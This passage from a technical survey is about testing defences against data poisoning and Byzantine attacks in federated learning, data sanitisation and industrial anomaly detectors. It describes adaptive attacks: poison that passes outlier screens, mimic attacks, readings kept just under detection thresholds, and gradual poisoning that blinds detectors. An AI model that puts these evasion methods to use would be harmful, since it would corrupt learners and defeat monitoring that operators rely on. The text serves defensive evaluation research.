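The simplest measurement is to run two identical systems on clean data, one without the defence and one with it, using the settings it will have in real use. *TraceGuard* tests its filter for captioned pictures this way. Because the data contained no poison, every removal was a false alarm. The filter removed 5% to 10% of the examples when they all came from one collection and 20% when they came from a mixture. Within the mixture, it removed 41% of the examples from one collection but only 6% from another of the same size. The loss measured on one dataset may therefore be a poor guide to the loss on another.

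Clean data may contain few weak signals, so the operator should insert some and record which they are. To test a spam filter, staff could mix 200 real examples of a new scam into 100,000 ordinary messages. If the screen keeps 90% of the ordinary messages but only 60% of the scam examples, it is biased against novelty. With 200 examples, the 60% figure is accurate to within about 7 percentage points. The operator should then compare how well filters trained with and without the screen catch later examples of the scam.

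It helps to insert signals of several strengths. If the learner discards evidence weaker than 0.1 in log-odds, a test that used only items of 0.2 would not detect any of the learning lost to that threshold.

To measure how much a defence slows learning from newcomers, the operator can add a new honest source and count how many contributions it makes before its inputs have half the effect of an established source's. To measure the delay in learning from genuine change, the operator can shift the data at a known time and count the rounds until the learner has absorbed half of the shift. This delay can depend heavily on a defence's settings. For example, with momentum, the running average used in distributed training, a participant's reports reflect half of a sudden change after about 7 rounds at a setting of 0.9, but after 69 rounds at 0.99.

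Tests with an attacker present need another control, a run that leaves the attacking participant out, because a participant who turns malicious also stops contributing honest data. Without this control, an operator might abandon a defence that was working. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, separated the effect of the attack from the effect of losing honest data, using real medical data from groups of four to six hospitals or regions. In one group, which classified skin lesions, the largest centre held 53% of the images. When it attacked, four robust rules that weighted every centre equally lost 11 to 13 points of accuracy. Leaving that centre out lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 points, so the attack itself accounted for only 2.3 to 3.8 points of the loss.

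### The price of using a median

For data that follow a bell curve, statisticians have long known how much precision the median gives up. If single readings have variance *σ*², then for large *n*

variance of the mean = *σ*²/*n*

variance of the median ≈ (*π*/2) × *σ*²/*n* ≈ 1.57 × *σ*²/*n*

A server that takes the median of participants' reports needs about 57% more of them to match the precision of the mean. A trimmed mean that drops a fifth of the values from each end needs only about 14% more. Krum uses a single participant's update, so in a model with many parameters it is roughly as precise as one participant's report, however many take part.

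These figures apply when readings follow a bell curve. If they follow the Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values, the median needs half as many observations as the mean to be equally precise.

More data makes up for lost precision but not for bias, which arises when data are lopsided. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of a quantity that is always at least 1 and has probability density 3/*x*⁴. Its mean is 1.5 and its median is about 1.26, because the rare large values pull up only the mean. A server that uses the median to estimate the mean will be off by about 0.24 even with unlimited honest participants.

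### What newcomers lose

Because the Influence Limiter makes raters earn their influence, honest newcomers have very little at first. In 2008 Resnick and Sami worked out how much information any equally robust design must lose in this way. They call a recommender (*n*, *c*)-robust if an attacker with at most *n* fake identities can do no more than *c* of immediate damage, added up over all items. In the worst case, any such recommender must discard an amount of information from each honest rater of order

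log(*n*/*c*)

The Influence Limiter discards at most a constant multiple of this, so a better algorithm could improve on it only by a constant factor.

The proof uses attackers who rate at random. A recommender has to limit their influence, but it cannot reliably tell an informed rater from a guesser until it has seen many ratings. A simplified version shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose half of all items are good and 1,000 fake identities guess. After *t* items, about 1,000/2^*t* of them have perfect records by luck. If the system then lets each one move a prediction from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1, a random guess raises the expected squared error by 0.16. To keep the expected damage from the next guesses below 1, the system must wait until

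(1,000/2^*t*) × 0.16 ≤ 1

which takes 8 ratings. An honest newcomer with seven correct ratings looks just like a lucky guesser and has to wait too. With a million fake identities, the wait is 18 ratings.

Resnick and Sami measure the loss in information because some ratings are more informative than others. In this example, someone who is always right provides 1 bit per rating, while someone who is right 70% of the time provides about 0.12 bits. If each must give up the same 7.3 bits, the second person needs about 62 ratings before the system can trust them.

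People who rate hundreds of items will hardly notice this loss, but someone who rates only five may never have any real influence. The logarithm grows slowly, so protecting against a thousand times as many identities requires only ten more ratings from a perfect rater. But it grows without limit, so a recommender that had to withstand an unlimited number of sybils would have to discard everything honest raters told it, which would make it useless.

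### Rare classes that disappear

Median-like rules can fail badly with no attacker present. Karimireddy and colleagues showed this on a dataset of handwritten digits in which each class was half as common as the one before. The first class made up half the images and the tenth about one in a thousand. They shuffled the images and divided them equally among 16 participants, each of whom computed a gradient from one image at a time.

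Images of the same digit produce similar gradients, and most of the 16 gradients in a round came from the two most common digits. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum treated the rest as outliers. Models trained with these rules learned only the two most common digits, so they reached only 75% accuracy, the share of those digits in the test set. On a test set with equal numbers of each digit, such a model would score about 20%. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this limit, because gradients from the rare digits still affected their results.

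Larger batches solve the problem if everyone draws from the same mixture, since each batch then contains several classes, but they do not help if participants hold different classes. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, tested this with 20 honest participants and another unbalanced set of digits. They also tried *bucketing*, which means averaging the updates in small random groups first. The table shows accuracy without any attack.

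| Rule | Same mixture for everyone | Different data for each | Different data, updates averaged in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 95.6% |

An attacker can exploit this bias without sending anything that looks unusual. In the *mimic attack*, all the malicious participants copy one honest participant's updates, which makes that participant's data look more typical than it is. With 5 attackers among 25 participants who held different digits, accuracy fell to 64% under the coordinate-wise median and 37% under Krum, while a plain average reached 93%. Pairing the updates raised accuracy to 79% under the median and 53% under Krum.

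### Who pays when a defence discards the unusual

Screening training examples also reduces what a model can learn from legitimate ones. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied EPIC, a defence that repeatedly removes examples whose gradients are isolated from the others. In one dataset of bird photographs, water birds on land made up 1.2% of the training images and poisoned images made up 1%. EPIC removed these two groups at similar rates and removed far fewer of the common kinds of image.

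To measure the harm, they compared EPIC with a version modified to spare the rare groups. When the task was to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom were blond men, accuracy for the worst-served group was 54.8% with the modified version and 40.5% with ordinary EPIC. Overall accuracy, the usual measure, did not reveal the harm, at 93.9% and 94.0% respectively. On the bird photographs, the worst-served group lost 3 to 7 percentage points, but those results varied a lot between runs.

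Rare groups are often hard to learn, so giving extra weight to hard examples may help them, but it also gives extra weight to poisoned examples. On the celebrity photographs, one such method raised the success rate of a backdoor from 0.3% to 97.7%. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, mislabelled examples from the group that is easiest for a model to learn are harder for it than any honest group. A method that boosts the hardest examples will then boost those first.

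*FedPCA* (2025) describes the same conflict in federated learning, where participants with rare data and participants with wrong labels both have high errors. Methods designed for fairness give both groups more weight, while methods designed for robustness give them less.

A limit on how much any one example can affect the model may inherently have this bias. When a model is trained on thousands of similar examples, each one adds little, but what it learns about a rare case may come from only a few. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) measured how much a trained model reveals about whether a particular example was in its training data. On differential privacy's *ε* scale, the figure was at least 1.145 for an example from a minority group and 0.043 for one from a majority group. A filter meant to reduce such leaks removed minority examples more often, and the model's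 accuracy for those groups fell.

Median-like rules can reduce the influence of large participants as well as small ones. In Malkani's tests without an attacker, these rules gave less influence to whichever hospitals sent the most distant updates. In the heart-disease data, the smallest hospital, with 30 patients, had its influence cut to between half and two thirds of an equal share. In the skin-lesion data, the largest centre's influence fell to less than half of an equal share, while the smallest centre gained influence. Krum did worst on the skin-lesion data, with 23.2% accuracy compared with 49.6% for a plain average.

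Weighting hospitals by their number of patients created a different problem. The hospital with 53% of the skin images determined the weighted median by itself, so the other five had almost no influence.

A defence that assumes too many attackers also harms honest participants. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies federated learning that gives more weight to participants whom the current model serves badly. Honest updates from these participants are large, so they look like attacks. A screen based on size rejected 22% to 36% of the updates from the worst-served fifth of honest participants and caught only 61% to 69% of malicious updates.

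FUSE instead uses 20 trusted examples of each class to check whether an update is a plausible mixture of the updates those classes would produce. It rejected at most 9.7% of the updates from the worst-served fifth and caught 86% to 99.8% of malicious updates. But the operator has to set the number of updates to reject. In one experiment this number stayed at four while the number of attackers fell from four to none. Accuracy hardly changed, but the share of honest participants' intended weight that survived screening fell from 84% to 61% in the worst case.

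### Grouping updates and balancing the trusted data

Otsuka and colleagues consider some form of mixing before aggregation necessary when participants hold different data. The simplest form is bucketing, which groups updates at random. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that groups of size *s* can multiply the attackers' share by *s*, and that random grouping sometimes puts similar updates together, so the groups differ as much as the individual updates did. An attacker can do the most damage in those rounds.

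Its alternative, *nearest-neighbour mixing*, replaces each update with the average of the updates closest to it, including itself. The number of updates in each average is the number of participants minus the number of expected attackers. In the experiments, this method estimated the honest average more accurately than bucketing did.

Nearest-neighbour mixing may still do little for someone with rare data. With 100 participants and 20 expected attackers, each average covers 80 updates. An honest update that is not among the 80 closest to anyone else's appears only in its own average, so its weight across all the mixed updates is 1 in 8,000, compared with 1 in 100 under equal weighting. The method brings updates closer together partly by leaving out those that bucketing would have kept.

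Mixing also takes extra computation and can reduce the share of attackers that a rule tolerates, according to *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026). Very small groups may not be able to use it. With four hospitals and one possible attacker, pairing leaves two averages, one of which may be corrupted, so there is no honest majority. Centred clipping needs no grouping, and it lost the least performance of the robust rules in Malkani's tests without an attacker. It stayed within 0.2 points of a plain average on two datasets and beat it by 2.5 points on the third.

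Screens that compare inputs with trusted examples can discard much more clean data when the trusted set is not balanced by class. *SAGE* (2026) describes a screen that finds poisoned images by comparing them with verified clean ones. It removed about 180 to 220 clean images when the verified set included equal numbers from each class, and about 1,500 to 2,200 when the set was a random sample. Balancing by class may not protect rare groups within a class, such as blond men among blond people. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest balancing the trusted set by group as well, but note that collecting enough labelled examples of rare groups can be difficult.

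### Choosing a threshold by its cost

Whether a defence is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is, and Malkani's skin-lesion results give a rough estimate of how likely it must be. Without an attack, the coordinate-wise median scored 5.3 points below a plain average. One attacking centre reduced the plain average's accuracy by a mean of 9.4 points and that of the robust rules by between 2.2 and 5.5. Even if the median lost only 2.2 points, it would score just 1.9 points above the plain average during an attack. Using it would therefore raise expected accuracy only if the probability of an attack were above about 74%. Centred clipping scored only 0.2 points below the plain average without an attack, so its threshold would be 3% to 5%, depending on where its loss during an attack falls between 2.2 and 5.5 points.

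The operator can choose a screen's cut-off in a similar way. The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration. Data arrives in batches, and a screen gives each batch a suspicion score. Honest scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while malicious scores have a mean of 2 and the same spread. The system discards every batch that scores above a cut-off *t*. Discarding an honest batch loses 1 unit of learning, and accepting a malicious one does 20 units of damage. If a batch is malicious with probability *p*, the expected cost per batch is

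20*p* × P(a malicious batch scores below *t*) + (1 − *p*) × P(an honest batch scores above *t*)

The cost is lowest where a slightly higher cut-off would add as much damage as it saved in learning. For these two bell curves, that point is

*t* = 1 + ½ ln((1 − *p*)/(20*p*))

The best cut-off is 1.8 if 1% of batches are malicious and 0.6 if 10% are. The table shows the total cost per 1,000 batches.

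| Cut-off | Honest batches discarded | Malicious batches accepted | Cost if 1% are malicious | Cost if 10% are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 0% | 100% | 200 | 2,000 |
| 1.8 | 3.6% | 42% | 120 | 874 |
| 0.6 | 27% | 8% | 288 | 408 |

When attacks are rare, the strict cut-off of 0.6 leads to a greater loss than having no screen. An operator who cannot tell which of the two attack probabilities is right might still prefer it, because choosing 0.6 when 1.8 was best loses 168 units, while the opposite mistake loses 466.

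Honest batches from a small group of users may also score higher because their data is unusual. If they score 1 point higher on average, the loose cut-off discards 21% of that group's batches and the strict one 66%. If those batches contain information that the system cannot get anywhere else, losing one should count for more than 1 unit, and the operator should raise the cut-off for that group or have staff check its batches by hand.

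Checking can help with everyone else's data too. If the system holds suspicious batches for review instead of discarding them, a false alarm may cause only a delay. Suppose this reduces the loss from each false alarm to a quarter of a unit. With 1% of batches malicious, the best cut-off falls from 1.8 to 1.1, and the screen accepts 19% of malicious batches instead of 42%. Staff would then have to review about 14% of all batches.

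## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

The best cut-off in that example depended on malicious batches having an average suspicion score of 2. An attacker who knows the cut-off can send milder batches that score just below it. The screen then catches none of them at any cut-off, but a stricter cut-off still reduces the harm each batch can do. A useful test therefore has to measure how much harm a batch can do while still passing the screen.

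### Damage against false alarms

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, 2016) ran into this problem at a room-sized water-treatment plant built for research. The plant keeps the water's pH near 7 by switching an acid pump on and off. Their detector predicts each reading from a model of the plant and keeps a cumulative sum of the prediction errors. In a first round of tests, it detected every attack, including one in which the pump kept running while its reported status was off.

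They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the plant model, the test and the alarm threshold. The attacker sent false pH readings that kept the sum just below the threshold. Even against a more detailed linear model, the pH fell below 5, acidic enough to damage the plant's filters, and no alarm sounded. If the operator lowers the threshold, the attacker redesigns the attack to stay below it. The detection rate is therefore 0% at every threshold, so it can't be used to compare thresholds or detectors.

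Urbina and colleagues replace the detection rate with two measurements for each threshold:

1. Find the attack that does the most damage while staying below the threshold, and record the damage per unit of time.
2. Run the detector on data without attacks, and divide the length of the run by the number of false alarms.

Each threshold gives one point on a graph of damage against the time between false alarms. The better detector allows less damage for the same time between false alarms.

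This suits gradual attacks because it counts harm that builds up without an alarm. Suppose an attacker has complete control of 100 readings and wants to add as much as possible to them in total. The table compares the totals, in standard deviations, under a cumulative sum test with an allowance of 0.5 and under a test that judges each reading separately.

| Readings between false alarms | Alarm level of the sum | Undetected total, cumulative sum | Undetected total, separate readings |
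|---|---|---|---|
| 168 | 4 | 54 | 275 |
| 465 | 5 | 55 | 307 |

Neither test detects anything, but one allows more than five times as much damage as the other. This gap is wider than the one Murguia and Ruths calculated because they sum squared errors, so their allowance has to cover all the ordinary noise. Raising the alarm level from 4 to 5 makes false alarms much rarer and lets the attacker add only one more unit.

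Urbina and colleagues found a similar contrast when the attacker tried to overflow a tank by making the reported water level rise more slowly than the real one. In undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes, the test of separate readings prevented an overflow only at thresholds that caused many false alarms. The cumulative sum prevented an overflow with about 170 minutes between false alarms. That interval is uncertain because the run without attacks lasted eight hours, long enough for only about three false alarms. The true interval could plausibly be anywhere from one to thirteen hours.

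These detectors used a fixed model of the plant. If the system keeps learning, the attack in the first step has to continue through every retraining, because the poisoned data the system accepts changes what it will accept next. Total damage at the end of a stated period is then a better measure than damage per minute, because the shift in the learner may level off or speed up over time.

### A test procedure

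The operator should fix the attacker's share, knowledge and time horizon before running any tests, to avoid the temptation to weaken the attacker after a bad result. The share should reflect what one party could manage, such as a number of requests per day or of verified accounts. For a cautious test, the operator should assume that the attacker knows the defence and all its settings. Repeating the test with a less informed attacker shows how much the protection depends on secrecy. The horizon should be at least as long as the system will run between careful comparisons with a trusted reference.

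The tester then designs the attack against the whole defence, including the screen, caps, aggregation rule and monitor, and redesigns the attack whenever a setting changes.

Stopping a test too early can even make the wrong defence look better. Suppose Kloft and Laskov's centroid detector starts with 1,000 points and an attacker supplies 5% of the inputs. The version with a fixed window and the version that never forgets have the same ceiling on how far the attacker can move them. After 1,000 inputs, the first has moved about 61% of the way to that ceiling and the second about 48%, so a test that ended there would make the second look safer. If damage is still rising when a test ends, the tester should report that as well as the final figure.

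The results should include damage, false alarms and recovery time, all measured with the same settings, because each figure means little alone. For example, a system that never learns cannot be poisoned, and one that raises an alarm at every input misses no attack. Recovery time is the number of inputs from the alarm until the system again performs about as well as an identical copy that was not attacked. If there is no alarm, the count can start when the attack ends. The tests with weak true signals should also use these settings.

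Testers may need one source of data to measure false alarms and another to measure the effects of attacks. Urbina and colleagues consider recorded data from a working plant best for counting false alarms, but a recording can't show how the plant would respond to an attack. Testers can run any attack in a simulator, but the false alarms it produces are less realistic.

### Attacks built to pass the screens

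In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested five screens, each of which discards the most unusual 5% of every class. Two were the distance and slab tests. The other three measure how badly a first model fits an example, how far the example lies outside the main directions of variation, and how far it is from its nearest neighbours. An older type of attack, adjusted to pass the distance and slab tests, could not raise a spam filter's error above 10%.

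The new attacks did much more damage with poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean ones. The table shows the error under whichever screen worked best.

| Data | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, spam or legitimate | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews | 12% | 29% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 0.7% | Little change |

The attacker places many poisoned examples close together, so that each has near neighbours and passes a screen for isolated points. In principle, this need not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common kinds of linear classifier and a fixed screen of a suitable shape, poisoned examples placed at just two distinct points, one in each class, can do as much damage as a more varied set.

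To pass the screen that checks how well a model fits each example, the attacker first chooses a bad model that still fits the clean data fairly well, then looks for poisoned examples that the bad model also fits. Training on these examples pulls the operator's model towards the bad one, so it fits them too and they no longer look unusual. Without this step, a similar attack on the spam filter reached only 10% error.

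The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method. When the operator trained the model in a way the attacker had not expected, the screen based on fit removed much of the damage, but the other four screens did not. Each attack poisoned a single training set, so the tests measure how much an adaptive attacker gains at one retraining but not how the damage accumulates over several.

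A weak attack can make a defence look safe. With 30% poison on the handwritten digits, one of the new attacks raised the error by 7.5 percentage points, while an earlier attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, designed for large amounts of poison, raised it by 39 points. Testers should try several methods before they treat a failed attack as evidence that a defence works.

### The same attacks with a different verdict

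Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, studied a neural network that learns to reconstruct a plant's sensor readings and raises an alarm when a reading differs too much from its reconstruction. They tried to poison it gradually so that it would raise no alarm during ten attacks recorded at SWaT, a small water-treatment plant in Singapore. The network, they concluded, resisted poisoning for all ten. Poisoning worked for four of the attacks only after they shrank those attacks to between a third and 70% of their original size. Adding two related sensors to the model then stopped three of the four, and lowering the alarm threshold stopped the fourth.

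In 2021, Kravchik and colleagues reported that most of the attacks they tried on the same plant's data succeeded. They had not invented a stronger attack. Both papers use the same two poisoning algorithms, assume an attacker who knows everything about the detector, and attack the same general kind of network. The test had changed in several ways:

- The 2020 paper used the recorded false readings, many of them far outside the sensor's normal range. The 2021 paper imitated the attacks by altering normal data, and scaled them differently.
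- The number of attacks fell from ten to seven, all on water-level sensors.
- The 2020 network trained on a stretch of normal data ten times as long as the attack. The 2021 network trained first on all the normal data, and then retrained on the latest part of it together with the poison.
- The 2020 network looked at two consecutive readings at a time, while the 2021 tests used sequences of 2 to 30.

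In the 2021 tests, the simpler algorithm hid six of the seven attacks at every sequence length, using between 1 and 39 poisoned stretches of data. Two of these, both on the first tank's level sensor, had failed in 2020 with the same four sensors in the model. Attack sizes are not directly comparable because the 2020 paper measured how far false readings went beyond the normal range, while the 2021 paper measured how far they were from the true readings. That difference may explain much of the reversal, since both papers found on artificial signals that false readings within the normal range were easier to hide. But the tests also differed in other ways, and the papers did not test the effect of each change separately.

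The 2021 tests stopped each attempt after 300 steps. On artificial signals, with no time limit, the algorithms could make the detector accept any attack within the range of its output. Kravchik and colleagues argue that genuine drift or a human operator would probably interrupt a very long attack. Their argument is reasonable, but because of the limit, some of the failed attempts show only that the attacker ran out of time. Running two detectors with different sequence lengths also slowed the attacker. In one test, the attacker still succeeded but needed 62 poisoned stretches instead of 5 or 8.

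In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) used the same algorithms in a more realistic test. None of 70 combinations of settings hid the attack when the attacker designed the poison for one type of neural network and the operator used another. The poison still reduced the errors of the operator's network by a comparable amount, so using a different type of network may be a fragile protection.

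They also attacked a simulated chemical plant whose controllers respond to false readings. These responses changed other sensors' readings and revealed the poison, so the attacker needed extra models to predict the responses and choose safe moments to add poison. With these models, all four planned attacks shut the plant down after 4 to 11 poisoned stretches. Three caused no alarm, and the fourth caused one only just before the shutdown. The same attack could succeed or fail depending on when it began, so a single run would not have been enough.

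The later papers show that a fully informed attacker can poison this kind of detector. They do not establish how well an attacker could do without knowing the network's design.

### Common faults in evaluations

Testing a defence only with attacks that predate it is an obvious mistake. Such tests missed the weakness of centred clipping, which Özfatura and colleagues exposed by designing an attack for it. The mistake is harder to notice when testers repeat the same attack at different alarm thresholds, because the resulting graph of detections against false alarms looks thorough even though it only covers an attacker who never reacts.

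Tests can also be too short to show an attack succeeding. In Urbina and colleagues' four-minute pH tests, the best model of the plant kept the water above pH 5. They calculated that the attacker would need a little over five minutes to push the pH below 5.

Some evaluations also rely on clean data the operator would not have. Koh and colleagues used clean data to set the strength of *regularization*, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small, though they acknowledge that a real operator would have to use the poisoned set. The choice matters because stronger regularization generally made their attacks more harmful under the distance test. A realistic test fits every average, threshold and setting on data the attacker could have altered, except for any trusted reference data the operator will actually keep.

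A test can easily leave out genuine drift. Kravchik and Shabtai excluded five other sensor attacks because the sensors involved behaved differently in the training and test periods, so the network modelled them badly. Excluding them made the effect of poisoning easier to isolate, but an operator most needs retraining for sensors like these. A fuller test would include a known genuine change, once without an attack and once with an attacker who pushes in the same direction.

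### What a proof adds

A successful attack shows that the worst case is at least that bad. A proof can show that it is no worse than some limit for every attack the proof's assumptions allow, including attacks nobody has thought of. If the damage from the strongest known attack is close to that limit, inventing more attacks will not change the estimate of the worst case much. Kloft and Laskov's formula and their simulated attacks gave similarly close figures for the share of the training data an attacker must control to get a web exploit accepted.

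Steinhardt and colleagues had also proved that the distance and slab tests together protect the handwritten digits against small amounts of poison, which explains why the attacks by Koh and colleagues had little effect on that dataset.

An operator should check what a proof assumes about the attacker's share, the starting data, and the stability of identities and of honest data, and also what the proof bounds. A bound on average displacement does not rule out a brief, large displacement that lets one exploit through, and a bound on overall error may allow every mistake to fall on one topic. Some bounds are too loose to help, such as the one differential privacy gives when many items are poisoned.

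If an assumption can fail during operation, such as an honest majority in each round of distributed training, the system should check it continuously.
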